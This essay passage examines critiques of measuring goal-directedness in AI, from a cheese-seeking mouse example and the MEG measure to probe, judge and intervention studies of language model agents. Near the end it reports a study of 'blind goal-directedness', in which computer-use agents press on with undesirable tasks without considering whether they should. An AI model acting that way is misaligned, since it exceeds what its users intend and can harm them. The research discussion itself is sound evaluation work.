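In Rajcic and Søgaard's first example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG score is always 0. They conclude that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, and that the measure is too permissive. This is an odd reading, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. The example is stronger evidence that MEG is too strict, since a mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese does have a goal, as Scheffler's cat did at an empty mousehole, yet MEG gives it a score of 0.

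Another objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no general method can choose between a goal and a slightly more detailed version of it. Experiments can rule out some descriptions, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but there will always be more to test. A goal may therefore have no single exact description, but the mouse could still have a goal and be more goal-directed than a marble.

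Their third objection is practical. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially. MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it assumes a single agent. This assumption seriously limits MEG's use for AI systems that work with people and other AI systems, although a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to compute.

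Rajcic and Søgaard argue against the mechanistic approach on the grounds that different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese might represent it only as something yellow. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task. They take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

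They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks. But the experiment shows only that their classifier could not identify the task from raw weights. The method they are criticising, from Xu and Rivera (2024), instead uses activations, the signals inside a network while it is working. Two networks can have very different weights and still produce activations that reveal what they are doing. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

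Rajcic and Søgaard describe their opponents as committed to "essentialism", meaning the assumption that a system has an underlying property for a test to find. This assumption is weaker than the essence-based account, since a system can have a real property that isn't part of its essence. A powers theorist, for example, could accept this assumption. MacDermott and colleagues use the word for a different view, that a system either is an agent or isn't.

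Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating many agents in a realistic environment and observing how their behaviour develops, instead of measuring goals. Researchers could look for persistence, sensitivity to norms, and interventions in the course of events without assuming that any agent has a particular internal goal. This could be a good way to find dangerous behaviour before people use a system. However, a simulated marble also persists, so researchers would still need a criterion for telling goal-directed persistence from other kinds.

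Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate the reply that such measures are useful even if they rest on simplifying assumptions. They largely accept it, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. They also find one objection to their own proposal convincing, that a simulation may soon be out of date because people's uses of AI keep changing.

### Tests on language model agents

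A system may fail any behavioural test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to separate the two. The method estimates what a model can do in controlled conditions, works out the best performance possible with those abilities, and compares the model's actual behaviour with that. On this approach, a weak model that uses all its abilities is more goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't.

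*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this concern with tests of robustness. The researchers first checked the agent's basic capabilities, then changed its environment and added tasks with several goals. The agent's performance held up when they transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its performance. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's activations, to test whether they could detect the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its next move.

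The distractions would not affect a marble. A marble in a bowl would not roll towards a second "bottom" painted on the side, whereas a falcon may chase a decoy. Being misled this way is a fault in pursuing a goal, but it also suggests that the system is responding to signs of the goal. A test that measured only robustness to distractions would rank the marble above the language model here.

Other studies use a judge to decide what an agent is aiming at. *Just Do It!?* (2025) examines "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate a computer, meaning that they press on with a task without considering whether they should. A language model judge receives a description of the problem behaviour, the task, and a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It decides separately whether the agent showed the undesirable intention and whether it fully carried it out. An agent can therefore be judged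 to have a goal it failed to achieve, a case that was difficult for the behavioural account. The researchers chose the form of record that brought the judge closest to agreement with human evaluators, so its standard for having an intention ultimately comes from human judgement.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also uses a language model as a judge, but only after intervening on the model being studied. The judge then decides whether the text that model produces matches a particular sub-goal. Interventions address a weakness of probes, which may find information about a goal that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If an intervention changes the behaviour, the altered state matters. However, the judge is given the sub-goal to look for, so a match is stronger evidence for one goal over others than for the model having goals at all.

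Models can also choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task in which they could choose what to learn. People explored gradually, and different people made different choices. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. The people were pursuing goals at least as clearly as the models, even though their choices varied more, so a system that reliably settles into the same end-state isn't necessarily more goal-directed than one that doesn't.
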